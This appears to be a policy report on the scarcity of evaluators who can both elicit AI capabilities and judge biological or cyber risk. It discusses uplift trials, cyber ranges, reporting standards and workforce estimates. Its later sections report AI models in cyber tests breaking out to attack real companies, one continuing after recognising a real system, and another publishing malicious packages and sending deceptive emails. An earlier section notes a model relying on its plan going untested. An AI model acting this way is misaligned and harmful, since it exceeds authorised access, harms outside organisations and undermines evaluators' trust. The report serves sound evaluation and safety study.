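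Reflection AI acknowledged that the sample was small but still concluded that neither model offers novices material help. That conclusion is too strong, because the trial can't distinguish a model that helps nobody from one that helps a small minority, which could be enough for a catastrophe. If a model could help one novice in ten, a group of ten would include nobody it could help about 35% of the time. One Kimi K3 user scored 56 points, about 85% of that group's total, and a security assessor would want to know what this person did differently.

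Reconciling a benchmark with a trial requires reading the records of what participants asked, what the model replied and what they did next. A biologist can tell whether the advice was wrong or the participant carried out good advice badly. An elicitation specialist can tell whether the participant never asked the right question, and whether a newer model or a better tool would have prompted them to ask it. The trial result could go out of date quickly if novices mostly failed because they asked poor questions, but it may hold for longer if they failed at the hands-on work. Two specialists could do this together if they read the same records and each understood the other's explanation well enough to question it.

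### Choices that need both skills

*Measuring Biological Capabilities and Risks of AI Agents* covers tests in which an AI agent carries out a multi-step scientific task. It describes how choices in defining, designing, running, scoring and documenting such a test change what the result implies about risk. Recent tests include several cases in which such a choice required knowledge of both biology and elicitation.

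A biologist first has to define the ability being assessed. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, tested whether seven AI agents could choose and operate specialised biological software. The agents managed the first steps, which could lower the expertise an attacker needs, and the study called for targeted tests of whether agents can use such tools for design. Getting a program to run is different from producing something that would work in a living organism, and a biologist has to define what separates the two. When an agent runs the software but doesn't produce a workable result, an elicitor has to make sure that a badly installed program wasn't the cause.

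Evaluators have to decide how much of the work a test should include. Cai says that SecureBio tries to measure one specific ability per test, which makes a result easier to interpret. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of agent tests from the same organisation, sketches a chain of evaluations that would follow a single project from choosing a pathogen to obtaining materials to programming a laboratory robot. Separate tests can miss errors that carry over from one step to the next. A biologist and an elicitor can decide together which steps to join, because the biologist knows which early errors would ruin the later work and the elicitor knows whether an agent is likely to lose track of the project over such a long run.

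Choosing how many attempts to allow is another decision that requires both elicitation skill and knowledge of biology. On an *ABC-Bench* task on designing DNA fragments, Beam passed 23 of 28 completed attempts, or 82%. Reflection AI excluded two more attempts that ran out of time after the agent repeatedly misused its tools. Counting them as failures gives 77%. But Beam solved all ten problems at least once in three tries, which gives 100%. The right figure again depends on whether an attacker can recognise a faulty design before the laboratory work, and a biologist is needed to judge that.

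Scoring can also hide a real ability. In the test of getting past DNA suppliers' checks, Reflection AI had three AI models mark each attempt against a guide. Beam averaged 28%. Its designs often used approaches that the guide didn't recognise, which received little or no credit. An elicitor reading the records could see that Beam had departed from the listed approaches, but only someone who knew the biology could say whether the unlisted ones might work. The records also show that Beam sometimes assumed a plausible plan would be enough because the evaluator would never try it out. An elicitor might ask whether the model could have done better if it had expected its plan to be tested.

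### What model reports leave out

Developers publish their results in model reports, also called system cards. Outsiders can judge the choices behind a test only if the report describes them. According to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), these reports often omit basic details about methods. Some describe a model as better than the average human without defining the humans' level of expertise. Others leave it unclear whether a low score is due to the model's limited ability, weak elicitation or safeguards active during the test.

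STREAM is a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks, developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies. Under the standard, a report should explain which threat model the test relates to and what result would count as evidence for or against a dangerous ability. It should also give details of the questions and marking, the elicitation, the spread of the model's scores, the human comparison and the reasoning behind the final conclusion. Readers would need some knowledge of biology to assess the threat model and the human comparison, and some experience of elicitation to assess the rest. The standard covers only reporting, so a company could follow it fully and still run a poor test.

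As of mid-2025, four of the eight companies in Ho and Berg's review (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had, to the reviewers' knowledge, published nothing about whether they tested for biological risk. Anthropic described ten biological tests for Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI described four for its o3 and o4-mini models. Even Anthropic's report left important gaps. In one trial, people using only the internet scored 25%, and Anthropic set its threshold for significant additional risk at five times that score, or 125%. Anthropic didn't state whether the scale went above 100%.

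Some of the secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed marking guide for a weapons task could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers share such details with an independent body, such as a government institute, which would then publish a statement about them. That body would also need people who can judge both the biology and the elicitation. But the range of a scoring scale or the number of test runs is unlikely to help anyone build a weapon. Because Reflection AI published the distribution of scores in its trial, readers can see how much of the difference between the two groups came from one participant. With only the averages, 6.6 for Kimi K3 and 0.4 for Beam, the gap would have looked consistent.

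### When models outscore the scientists who write the tests

In *When AI outgrows our best scientists*, written as he stepped down as head of SecureBio's AI group, Donoughe describes a limit of tests in which scientists write the questions and other scientists check the answers. Once a model knows more than the best of these scientists, they can no longer supply reliable answers, and the test can't distinguish a very good model from a better one.

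He proposes getting around this with tasks that are too hard for experts but can still be checked, such as predicting the result of an experiment that nobody has done yet. Running the experiment then provides the answer. He acknowledges that this won't work for a new theory or research direction, whose value may not become clear for years. The approach also costs more than a question set, because somebody has to run the experiments.

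Donoughe doubts that tacit knowledge will keep experts necessary for long. He reports that scientists, when studied carefully, tend to overestimate their abilities, their agreement with one another and the difficulty of writing down what they know. If experts disagree more than they think, some of their low scores on the VCT may reflect disagreement with the official answers rather than ignorance. Donoughe's post gives no data for these observations, and he says that how much expertise is truly tacit is an open empirical question. The observations also concern the intellectual part of a scientist's work, so they are only weak evidence about whether a novice could carry out a procedure by hand.

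Some kinds of expertise are already losing value in assessment. A general biologist who writes textbook questions or marks answers from their own knowledge adds little when the model knows more. Only people with unusual specialist knowledge could have written World-Class Biology, because its questions depend on insights that are often unpublished, and PhD-level biologists average below 15% on them. SecureBio relies on a large network of such experts. As models improve, fewer people can write questions for these tests that a model might fail.

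Other work still needs domain experts, even though they know less than the model. SecureBio's biologists found that GPT-5.6 Sol could give experts meaningful help with sensitive tasks but still needed human input because its judgement and perspective were limited. They saw this by working with the model, which had outscored every expert on the written tests. Deciding which step holds attackers back, or whether a method is too awkward to matter, also depends more on experience of how laboratory projects succeed and fail than on recalling facts.

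Donoughe expects researchers to look more closely at how scientists and AI work together, because testing the model alone can be misleading. He warns that controlled uplift studies will overestimate performance in some ways and badly underestimate it in others. A biologist planning a study of how scientists use AI has to choose realistic work, recognise good results and understand a good deal about elicitation, or how people get the most from an AI system. A biologist who only writes and marks questions can leave elicitation to a colleague.

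## What does expertise in offensive cybersecurity add to an assessment?

In cybersecurity, evaluators can test much of the harmful act itself. They can build a network for a made-up company, let a model attack it and record how far it gets, which nobody could do with a dangerous pathogen. A program can often score the attack. But evaluators still need security practitioners, such as penetration testers, to decide what the network should contain, judge whether a success there would carry over to a real target, and keep the attack from leaving the test.

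Practitioners know how real intrusions tend to go. *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) modelled one of its test networks on the 2017 breach of Equifax, an American credit-reporting company. The attackers got in through a software flaw that had been public for two months, found plain-text passwords, and used them to take data from 48 databases. This required linking ordinary weaknesses across many machines, an ability that a test made up of separate puzzles would miss.

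### A simulated attack in 32 steps

UK AISI built a simulated corporate network, "The Last Ones", to test whether a model can link steps in this way. The model has to steal data from a protected internal database, which takes 32 steps across several machines. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. The model works with standard security tools and a simple ReAct scaffold. McFadyen and colleagues explain that the steps fall into nine milestones, so evaluators can measure partial progress.

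AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first full completions in April 2026. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for GPT-5.5 and for a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview:

| Model | Reported | Average steps completed | Full completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 16 of 32 | none |
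| Claude Mythos Preview | April | 22 of 32 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May | not given | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May | not given | 6 of 10 |

The rise from three completions to six may be partly luck. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, the newer one would still get at least six of their nine successes about 18% of the time by chance. Results on a second range, "Cooling Tower", are better evidence of improvement, because the newer version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and the earlier version never did.

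Someone who knows offensive cybersecurity needs to interpret step counts. Completing 16 of 32 steps does not necessarily mean overcoming half the difficulty, since a single obstacle may stop a model that could complete most of the later steps. The earlier version of the model failed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment, but AISI pointed out that it had got stuck in the ordinary computer network before reaching the industrial part. Without that explanation, the failure might have looked like weakness in attacking industrial equipment.

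The results also depend on the token budget. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per run, and Mythos Preview was still making progress at that limit. AISI stopped some older models at 10 million, so they might have made more progress with the larger budget.

The range lacks much of what protects a real company, including active defenders and defensive software, and it doesn't penalize a model for setting off alarms. The model also starts with access to the network. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended systems once it had network access.

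Defenders could greatly reduce an attacker's chance of success. If they had a 5% chance of noticing the attacker and shutting it out at each of the 32 steps, only 0.95^32, or about 19%, of otherwise successful attacks would go unnoticed, and a 60% success rate would fall to about 12%. With a 1% chance per step, it would fall only to about 43%. Someone who has worked against monitored networks can judge which detection rate is more realistic and which steps are most likely to expose an attacker. They would also know that a model may act more quietly when noise could get it caught, which can't be tested on an undefended range. AISI plans to add monitoring and real-time incident response to future ranges.

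### When security experts design the model's tools

Singer and colleagues tested how much a model's performance depends on expert-designed tools. They built 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines. With each of two set-ups, they gave Claude Sonnet 4 five attempts of up to 75 minutes at every network.

In the first set-up, the model entered commands directly and followed a prompt the researchers had written with a security expert at an AI company. It captured a key machine or piece of data in only 3 of the 40 networks. To find out why, the researchers compared logs from several models with solutions they had prepared by hand. Depending on the model and network, 47% to 90% of the work was irrelevant to the attack, and the models carried out 6% to 41% of the relevant tasks incorrectly. Sonnet 4 also often repeated a break-in to run another command on the same machine. Professionals usually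 set up a stable connection instead, because a long chain of break-ins is fragile.

In the second set-up, Incalmo, the model plans the attack but leaves the details to other software. It chooses among five tasks that correspond to the usual stages of an intrusion, such as scanning a network or moving to another machine. Conventional programs then carry out the tasks using methods that security professionals rely on. Other software records what the attacker has learned and suggests possible routes. The difference was very large:

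| Result with Claude Sonnet 4 | Expert-written prompt | Incalmo |
|---|---|---|
| At least one target captured | 3 of 40 networks | 37 of 40 networks |
| At least one target captured in every attempt | none | 28 of 40 networks |
| All targets captured over five attempts | none | 9 of 40 networks |

The researchers then removed parts of Incalmo to see which ones mattered. Without the five tasks, none of ten models succeeded in any of ten networks, even though they could still use 19 smaller actions and consult the record of the network. With the tasks but without direct access to the record and suggested routes, models succeeded in one to five fewer networks than with the full system. The choice of model mattered less, since all ten captured something in at least six networks with the full system.

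Elicitation needed domain knowledge here, and a prompt written by an expert wasn't enough. The researchers had to know how professionals divide up an intrusion, then build software for the parts the model did badly. An elicitation specialist without a security background could have seen from the logs that the model was losing track of a long task, but might not have known which five tasks to give it instead.

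The 37 successes don't all reflect the model's own skill, however. In an example Anthropic published, the toolkit supplied the information about a vulnerability and handled the break-in automatically, so the model needed no domain knowledge at that point. The result is relevant to an attacker who has such a toolkit, and Incalmo's code is public, but it is much weaker evidence of what someone could do with only the model. In an account of an earlier version, Anthropic said that the researchers had built some of the tools for these particular scenarios and that attacks on real networks would require new ones. The simulated networks also had no defenders, and the study covered only known vulnerabilities.

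Newer models need less of this help. In Anthropic's example, Claude Sonnet 3.5 stopped before finding a target when it had only standard tools, while Sonnet 4.5 recognised a vulnerable application in about two minutes. The models that completed The Last Ones also used a simple scaffold. Expert-designed tools can still reveal an ability earlier than standard ones. An evaluator who relied on the expert-written prompt in 2025 would have seriously underestimated what the same model could do with better tools.

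### The price of a hard test

Tests also become too easy as models improve. AISI's set of separate cyber tasks includes only six that it estimates would take an expert eight hours or more. Even with a cap of 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt under the same cap, and the sixth on every attempt once AISI lifted it. AISI also has few human timings for these six tasks, because collecting them takes a lot of skilled people's time.

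Evaluators can make a test harder by using unpublished vulnerabilities, so that a model can't have learned the answers in training. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, Chris Canal, head of the evaluation company EquiStamp, described a request to build a "hard mode" version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark this way. He said that doing so responsibly would mean buying information about the flaws on the exploit market, where one can cost $50,000 to $100,000 and the Russian and North Korean governments bid up prices. A set of 40, the size of a benchmark that Anthropic used in early 2025, would therefore cost $2 million to $4 million, not including the cost of building the test.

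Such a test could also go out of date quickly. Once the software's maker learns of a flaw and publishes a fix, the answer may appear in later models' training data. If the evaluator keeps the flaw secret to preserve the test, the software's users remain exposed. Buying, checking and storing this information safely requires people who know both the software and the exploit market.

Whether the expense is worthwhile depends on the threat model. Testing whether a model can discover new flaws requires targets whose flaws the model has not seen. To test for an attack like the one on Equifax, known flaws in an unfamiliar network may be enough. Canal said that one AI company had dismissed his concern about cost by suggesting that its model could look for new vulnerabilities on the open internet. That would save the purchase price but move the test from a controlled environment to other people's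 systems.

### Tests that reached real organisations

In 2026, several models under test got into real systems without anyone intending it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, six of which had led to unauthorised access to three organisations. The company started the review after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, in which models broke out of an isolated environment through an unknown flaw. Anthropic's models did not need to break out, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the security firm running the test environment, had left them with internet access. Anthropic had told the models in the prompt that they had none, and had set them capture-the-flag challenges. Irregular had also worked with UK AISI on token budgets.

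In one challenge, the fictional target shared its name with a real domain. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target in four runs, found the real company online and attacked it, eventually reaching a database with several hundred rows of live data. It recognised that the system was real, but this did not make it stop. In another challenge, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. In the third, an internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after concluding that the company was unrelated to the exercise.

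Three other developers reported incidents in Irregular's tests:

| Developer | What happened | How it became public |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Three models got into systems at three organisations | Own announcement, 30 July |
| OpenAI | A model exploited a real site that shared the fictional target's name | Own announcement, 4 August |
| Meta | A model exploited a flaw in a third-party service | Company statement, early August |
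| Google | Gemini got into systems at three companies in May | Confirmation on 18 September, after a press report |

According to Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026), Irregular described the Meta case as the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed. Google's case included another name clash, in which Gemini guessed a password. Gemini found credentials for the other two companies in public online repositories. In The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), Google said the model had stopped in all three instances. Google also said it had informed those affected but saw no need for public disclosure because the model had done no damage.

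### Irregular's explanation

*Addressing Recent Incidents*, by the contractor Irregular, focuses on the name clash. Irregular normally checks that a fictional company's name doesn't belong to a real company or website, but the check missed this little-known domain. In the scenario, a malicious employee was trying to reach a company's database. The instructions gave internal addresses for the simulated target, and most runs kept to them. Irregular says incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns.

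Irregular runs at least thousands of simulations before a model's release. Even at a rate of 1 incident in 10,000 simulations, a batch of 5,000 would produce at least one about 39% of the time. Irregular says it usually has only 48 to 72 hours for an evaluation, and that ordinary monitoring tools struggle because they flag simulated attacks as well as real ones. It argues that realistic tests need some controlled internet access, since real attackers use the internet. After the incidents, however, Irregular cut off access entirely until it had a new containment process, according to a source in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026).

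Several security specialists were unconvinced. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec said that Irregular should have solved the monitoring problem before selling tests. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected to Irregular's suggestion that a shared root cause makes several incidents one. His objection is well founded, because Anthropic described three different scenarios, and only one involved the name clash that Irregular discussed in detail. The incidents had the open internet connection in common.

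### Operational skill

Someone who knows how to attack a network won't necessarily contain an attack safely. Irregular had plenty of experience with both models and offensive security. Its *From Scripts to Strategy* recounts how the firm had assessed successive generations of Claude and tested the Claude 4 models on 48 challenges in fields from cryptography to network attacks. The faults in 2026 were more basic, and Anthropic said that either company could have checked every route to the internet beforehand, watched the runs live or read the records more carefully.

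Some of the missing precautions draw on both skills. Penetration testers normally agree with a client on which systems they may attack. Anthropic's prompt set no such limits, and the company thinks clear limits would probably have kept Claude off the internet. An elicitation specialist would expect a model that can't reach its target to try something else, which is how two of the three incidents began. Checking that the simulated target works therefore makes a test safer and more accurate.

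Even experts who choose to allow internet access can misjudge what a model will do. The Record reported that in a separate UK AISI evaluation with internet access, Mythos 5 created false identities, planted malicious code in a real software project and sent deceptive emails to its developers. AISI said it had not expected the behaviour to be so extensive or severe, according to CyberScoop, though it found no resulting harm. The institute has one of the largest evaluation teams in the world, so hiring more people with both skills would not by itself prevent such surprises, and evaluators also need containment that works when their predictions are wrong.

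The incidents also provide some accidental evidence about real targets. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic first managed to reach had noticed the intrusion, so the lack of defenders in The Last Ones may be realistic for some organisations. But the models used basic methods such as exploiting weak passwords, and Irregular said the domain in its scenario lacked several common protections. A security practitioner would not take these successes as evidence that the same models could get into a well-defended bank.

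### Four developers with one supplier

Four competing developers used Irregular, so a fault in its test environment affected all of them. If a supplier's scaffold or tasks make one developer's model look weaker than it is, they may do the same to the others, and agreement between the results would give false confidence. A developer that wants an independent check should use an evaluator with a different environment and tests.

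Sharing a supplier also has advantages. Results are easier to compare when models take the same tests, and the supplier can quickly pass a warning from one developer to another. Anthropic told Irregular about its findings on 27 July, and OpenAI says Irregular notified it two days later. But the earliest incidents dated from April, and Anthropic found its own only by searching old records.

Public disclosure took longer. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, contrasts Irregular's warnings in late July with the developers' separate announcements. Irregular said it had delayed its own report until the relevant customers had commented. The delay is understandable for a contractor, but it left outsiders dependent on what each customer chose to publish. UK AISI's report on its own incident was more useful to other evaluators. According to The Record, AISI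 named the models, gave the number of incidents and the detection times, and promised an independent review.

Developers' reliance on Irregular suggests that there are few qualified competitors or that switching to them is difficult. It doesn't prove that nobody else could do the work, because developers may prefer a supplier they have used before, especially when they have to hand over an unreleased model and need results in days.

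### Is the shortage milder than in biology?

Suitable people are probably easier to find in cybersecurity. Companies routinely pay for penetration tests, so many practitioners attack networks legally as part of their job. They can also practise on simulated systems and see within minutes whether an attack worked. Much of elicitation is software work, so a penetration tester needs to learn less than a virologist would to build scaffolds. Automatic scoring also lets a small team run many tests without an expert marking every answer.

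These advantages apply mostly to routine tests. A program can confirm that a model found a flag, but it can't determine whether the same attack would work against people trying to stop it. Checking for the flag also didn't reveal that models had left Irregular's simulation. The most relevant experience comes from long operations against defended networks, and it is harder to hire than ordinary penetration-testing skill. Scale AI's *AI Is Moving at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) proposes that government agencies which understand offensive cyber operations supply the expertise for cyber tests, while outside companies build and run them. Scale AI would benefit from this arrangement, but it is plausible because some of this knowledge is secret.

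A badly isolated cyber test can harm people outside the evaluation while it is running, whereas a badly designed virology question can produce a misleading score. The shortage of evaluators is probably milder for standard cyber evaluations than for virology, but it may be just as serious for tests hard enough to challenge the newest models, because those tests need people who can both elicit the model's abilities and contain it. A surplus of penetration testers would not necessarily meet that need.

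## How many people have both skills, and why are they so few?

Nobody appears to have counted the people who combine elicitation skill with expertise in a dangerous domain. A count would first need a definition, and no professional body decides who qualifies. A penetration tester who has spent two years building scaffolds probably would, but a virologist who has written questions for a single test might not. The best substitutes for a count are estimates of the total number of people who work in outside assessment, and calculations based on guessed proportions.

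### The outside workforce

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialised non-profits and government institutes had "only a few hundred" full-time employees who focused on the safety of frontier AI. They worked from public information about the main organisations. Several of them work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, so they know the field well, but their employers would also benefit if it grew. They give headcounts for only three organisations:

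| Organisation | Staff, January 2026 | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| METR | about 21 to 50 | Autonomous work by AI systems |
| Apollo Research | about 15 to 20 | Deception by models |
| UK AISI | over 100 technical staff | Several risks, including biology and cybersecurity |
| CAISI | not given, but far fewer resources than UK AISI | Several risks, including biology and cybersecurity |
| SecureBio | not given | Biology |
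| Irregular | not given | Cybersecurity |
| Transluce | not given | The internal workings of models |
| EU AI Office | not given | Supervision of general-purpose models under EU law |

If UK AISI had exactly 100 technical staff, the headcounts for METR, Apollo and UK AISI would add up to between 136 and 170. Few people at METR and Apollo test whether a model could help with a weapon, because both organisations concentrate on other risks. UK AISI's figure covers all its technical teams. There is no figure for SecureBio or Irregular, which specialise in the two domains. The headcounts date from before September 2026, when developers began to embed outside evaluators, and hiring may have changed them since.

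The number of dual-skilled evaluators in these organisations must be well below a few hundred, since the total includes engineers, managers and specialists in other risks. The whole pool could be larger, because the estimate leaves out developers' own staff, academics, part-time experts such as those in SecureBio's network, and ordinary security firms. Brundage and colleagues describe conventional security auditing as mature and widely used, and some of the penetration testers who do it may have taught themselves to run AI agents without any evaluator knowing.

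### A calculation with guessed inputs

Another way to estimate the number is to start with domain specialists and remove those who could not do the work. Suppose there are 10,000 specialists in the relevant parts of biology and cybersecurity, and 1% of them have experience in elicitation. That leaves 100 people. If 60% work for AI developers, 40 remain. If conflicts of interest or a lack of security clearance rule out half of the rest, 20 people are available to test models independently.

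All four inputs are guesses, and the result is sensitive to them:

| Inputs | People available |
|---|---|
| Starting guesses | 20 |
| 3% of specialists have elicitation experience, not 1% | 60 |
| Developers employ 40% of dual-skilled people, not 60% | 30 |
| Conflicts and clearance rule out a quarter, not half | 30 |
| All three of these changes | 135 |
| 0.5% have elicitation experience, developers employ 75%, and conflicts and clearance rule out 70% | about 4 |

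The calculation is therefore useful for comparing remedies, but it is not evidence that the real number is near 20. If a programme taught elicitation to another 100 domain specialists and the same share became unavailable as in the first 100, the number available would rise from 20 to 40. It would rise to 70 if none of the newly trained people went to work for developers, so where people work after training matters as much as how many are trained.

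The share of people excluded for conflicts of interest also depends on the rules. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, endorse barring people from evaluating a company if they or their immediate family directly hold its shares. Under that rule, a former OpenAI employee with OpenAI shares could still test Anthropic's models. Brundage and colleagues would let shareholders contribute to an audit if they disclosed their holdings, but not lead it. They worry that excluding shareholders entirely could leave too few qualified people. Similarly, evaluators need security clearance only for tests that use classified information.

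The starting figure of 10,000 may be too low for cybersecurity, but far fewer people than that have worked hands-on with dangerous viruses. The 20 people would also have different expertise. An expert in breaking into company networks can't judge whether a virology procedure would work, so only two or three of the 20 might be suitable for a particular assessment.

### Learning two crafts

The most obvious cause of the shortage is the time it takes to learn both skills. In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) argue that writing test questions that still challenge the best models requires deep domain knowledge, judgement that can't be reduced to written rules, skill in designing tests, and familiarity with how AI systems fail. They argue that even a highly qualified professional will not write good questions without that familiarity, and that the combination is rare because expertise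 takes years of practice. Their description nearly fits an evaluator with both skills, though it concerns writing questions rather than eliciting answers. They don't measure how many people meet it.

Elicitation probably takes less time to learn than virology, but the skill may go out of date quickly. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro?* (2025) draws on interviews with practitioners of AI assurance, a broad field that covers checks on systems from hiring software to frontier models. One practitioner estimated that the methods for evaluating AI agents were "80% non-overlapping" with those for earlier generative systems. If that is even roughly right, a biologist who learned to test chatbots in 2024 would have had to learn mostly new methods to test agents, while also keeping up with biology.

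The share of specialists with both skills depends on whether those who have one are more likely to have the other. Suppose one specialist in ten understands how models fail and one in ten can design a sound test. If the skills are unrelated, one specialist in a hundred has both. If the same people tend to acquire both, perhaps because they enjoy tinkering with software, the share could approach one in ten. Nobody seems to have measured how closely the skills are related in cybersecurity or biology, but the relation is probably closer in cybersecurity.

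### Knowledge that stays with developers

Elicitation is also hard to learn because much of the practice happens inside AI companies. Brundage and colleagues say that outside assessors apply only a fraction of the effort of the most sophisticated internal teams. Most outsiders have the same access as ordinary users. Without a version of a frontier model that doesn't refuse requests, or the ability to train the model further, they can't practise some of the most powerful techniques on it. Written accounts are of limited help because many evaluations depend on proprietary prompts, specialised staff and technical settings that evaluators don't fully document.

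Open-weight models have weakened this barrier, because a motivated penetration tester can practise most elicitation techniques on them without working for an AI developer. Outsiders still have difficulty learning how the newest closed models behave, including faults that appear only in those models' own software. Brundage and colleagues mention some faults that appear only after hours of testing and others that affect only very large, slow models.

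Secrecy about the tests has a similar effect. Published questions could help an attacker, and developers could train on them. Esposito and Zhang therefore favour keeping live questions secret while disclosing how experts wrote and checked them. This would protect the test, but trainees would still lack the best examples to study. Someone who wants to learn to write hard virology questions may have to join one of the few organisations that already write them.

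### Pay, shares and clearance

Developers can probably pay staff more than most of the organisations that test their models can, but the evidence is indirect. Brundage and colleagues report that governments struggle to build and keep enough expertise. They want any body that oversees AI auditors to be able to pay more than government salaries, because it would have to compete for staff while overseeing a lucrative industry. A comparison of salaries or job advertisements for the same role at developers and outside evaluators would be better evidence, but none seems to be public.

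The evidence about shares is somewhat stronger. According to Brundage and colleagues, many experts in frontier AI hold shares in the companies that develop it, and former employees of private companies may find it hard to sell theirs at short notice. A job at a developer can therefore keep someone out of the pool of independent evaluators both while they work there and after they leave. Long waiting periods before former employees may audit a company would reduce the pool further. Where such a period would be too restrictive, Brundage and colleagues suggest that recent employees could do narrow technical work for an auditor without leading the audit.

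Security clearance is harder to assess as a cause of the shortage. Governments can call on cleared experts whom a private evaluator could not easily hire, as the American institute did when it tested o1. But it is unclear from this how many otherwise suitable people lack clearance, or how many assessments would have needed it. A well-designed question about a failed laboratory procedure, for example, may require no classified information.

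National borders also limit which evaluators a developer can use. Brundage and colleagues note that rules on moving data abroad can stop foreign auditors from working on a country's AI systems, and that political rivalry may make governments and companies unwilling to give them access. All eight founding members of the AI Evaluator Forum are in the United States or the United Kingdom. Capable evaluators in China may therefore be unable to test American models before release, and vice versa.

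### An unsettled profession

A biologist who wants to move into this work has no standard route. The Ada Lovelace Institute's interviewees broadly agreed that assurance should establish whether AI systems and the claims about them are trustworthy, but they disagreed about which activities this involved and even used the word "audit" in different ways. According to Kalkar and colleagues, neither the criteria nor the institutions for certifying AI evaluators exist yet. Without them, a virologist may find it hard to prove to an employer that they have learned elicitation.

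Confidentiality may also put off academics. Developers usually commission assessments under private contracts that limit what evaluators can disclose. A young scientist who spends two years on such work might have few publications to show a university afterwards. Establishing how much this matters would take a survey of scientists who declined evaluation jobs.

Efforts to build an AI assurance profession have begun in Britain. In BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*, the computer scientist Wendy Hall, a member of the consortium, calls it an important step towards making AI assurance "a recognised and respected profession". The trade association techUK's *One year on* describes the field's skills and competencies framework as "emerging" and proposes testing it against practitioners' experience.

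Growth in AI assurance might do little for the assessment of dangerous capabilities, however. The Ada Lovelace Institute cites an estimate that more than 500 companies offer AI assurance in the UK, about 80 of which specialise in it. A few hundred people assess frontier AI, whereas many of these companies may check hiring tools for bias or help clients follow regulations. The interviewees' three core areas of knowledge were technical skill, law and policy, and risk management. Virology and hacking were not among them, although several practitioners said that frontier systems might call for different methods and domain expertise. A training scheme built around the three core areas could produce many competent auditors without producing any evaluators who have both skills.

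### Esposito and Zhang's model of rising costs

The causes so far concern the supply of evaluators. Esposito and Zhang also consider why the need for them might grow faster than anyone pays to meet it. They start from the idea that a benchmark score is an imperfect signal of a model's true quality:

s = q + ξ + ε/B

Here s is the score, q is the model's true quality, ξ is a systematic bias (such as from having seen the questions in training), ε is random noise, and B is the benchmark's validity (how well it separates one leading model from another). When B falls, the noise term grows and the score becomes less informative. If B halves, the variance due to noise quadruples.

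Each question adds to B according to its power to separate models:

d = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

In this formula, θ is the question's difficulty, c is the capability of the best models, and z, between 0 and 1, is how familiar developers or models already are with the question. φ is highest when θ equals c, because a question can't distinguish between the leading models if they all get it right or all get it wrong. As c rises, easy questions stop contributing and test makers have to write harder ones. A question that was too hard at first becomes more useful for a while, so test makers can gain some time by including a few of these.

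Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of writing a question, C(θ), rises faster and faster with its difficulty, θ, because very skilled question writers are rare. A useful question has to be about as difficult as the best models can manage, c, so replacing one costs about C(c), which also rises faster and faster as models improve. They take skill to be roughly log-normal, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. Among 10,000 specialists, about 1,590 would be at least one standard deviation above average on the logarithmic scale, about 230 at least two, and only 13 or 14 at least three. Raising the requirement from one standard deviation to two reduces the number of candidates sevenfold, and raising it from two to three reduces it seventeenfold. If each improvement in the models required question writers one standard deviation more skilled, recruitment would soon become very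 difficult.

In the last part of the model, the organisation that makes a valid benchmark receives only a share, α, of the benefit to society, where α is less than 1. It stops investing when its own return on the next pound falls below a pound, even though society would still gain from more investment. Suppose, for illustration, that investing £I million creates benefits worth £20√I million. The best investment for society is then £100 million, but a producer that receives 30% of the benefit would invest only £9 million. In this example, the producer's investment is proportional to the square of α, so a producer that received half the benefit would invest a quarter of the ideal amount.

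### How well the model holds up

The conclusions follow from the assumptions, but the mathematics doesn't show that the assumptions are right. Esposito and Zhang don't measure the distribution of skill among evaluators, and their label for the top group, the "evaluative 1%", comes from their earlier theoretical work. Both that figure and the 1% in the supply calculation are guesses, so the match between them isn't evidence for either. Esposito and Zhang say more research is needed on the size of α and on how evaluators' qualifications relate to the difficulty of their questions.

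Difficulty also has no natural unit, so whether the cost curve bends upwards depends on how one numbers the levels of difficulty. A different numbering could make the same costs form a straight line. A better test would track what experts charge each year for a question that still separates the leading models, but Esposito and Zhang have no such data.

Esposito and Zhang's data come from micro1, a company that recruits professionals to train and evaluate AI systems. The data cover more than 1,000 people in law, medicine, engineering and finance, who on average earned about 15% to 25% more per hour on the platform than in their main jobs. The premium was close to zero for routine tasks and 35% to 50% for people in the top quarter by task difficulty and scarcity of credentials. Adjusted for field, credentials and experience, the premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest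 quarter of tasks than for the easiest. The gap stayed large when Esposito and Zhang also accounted for how long the tasks took.

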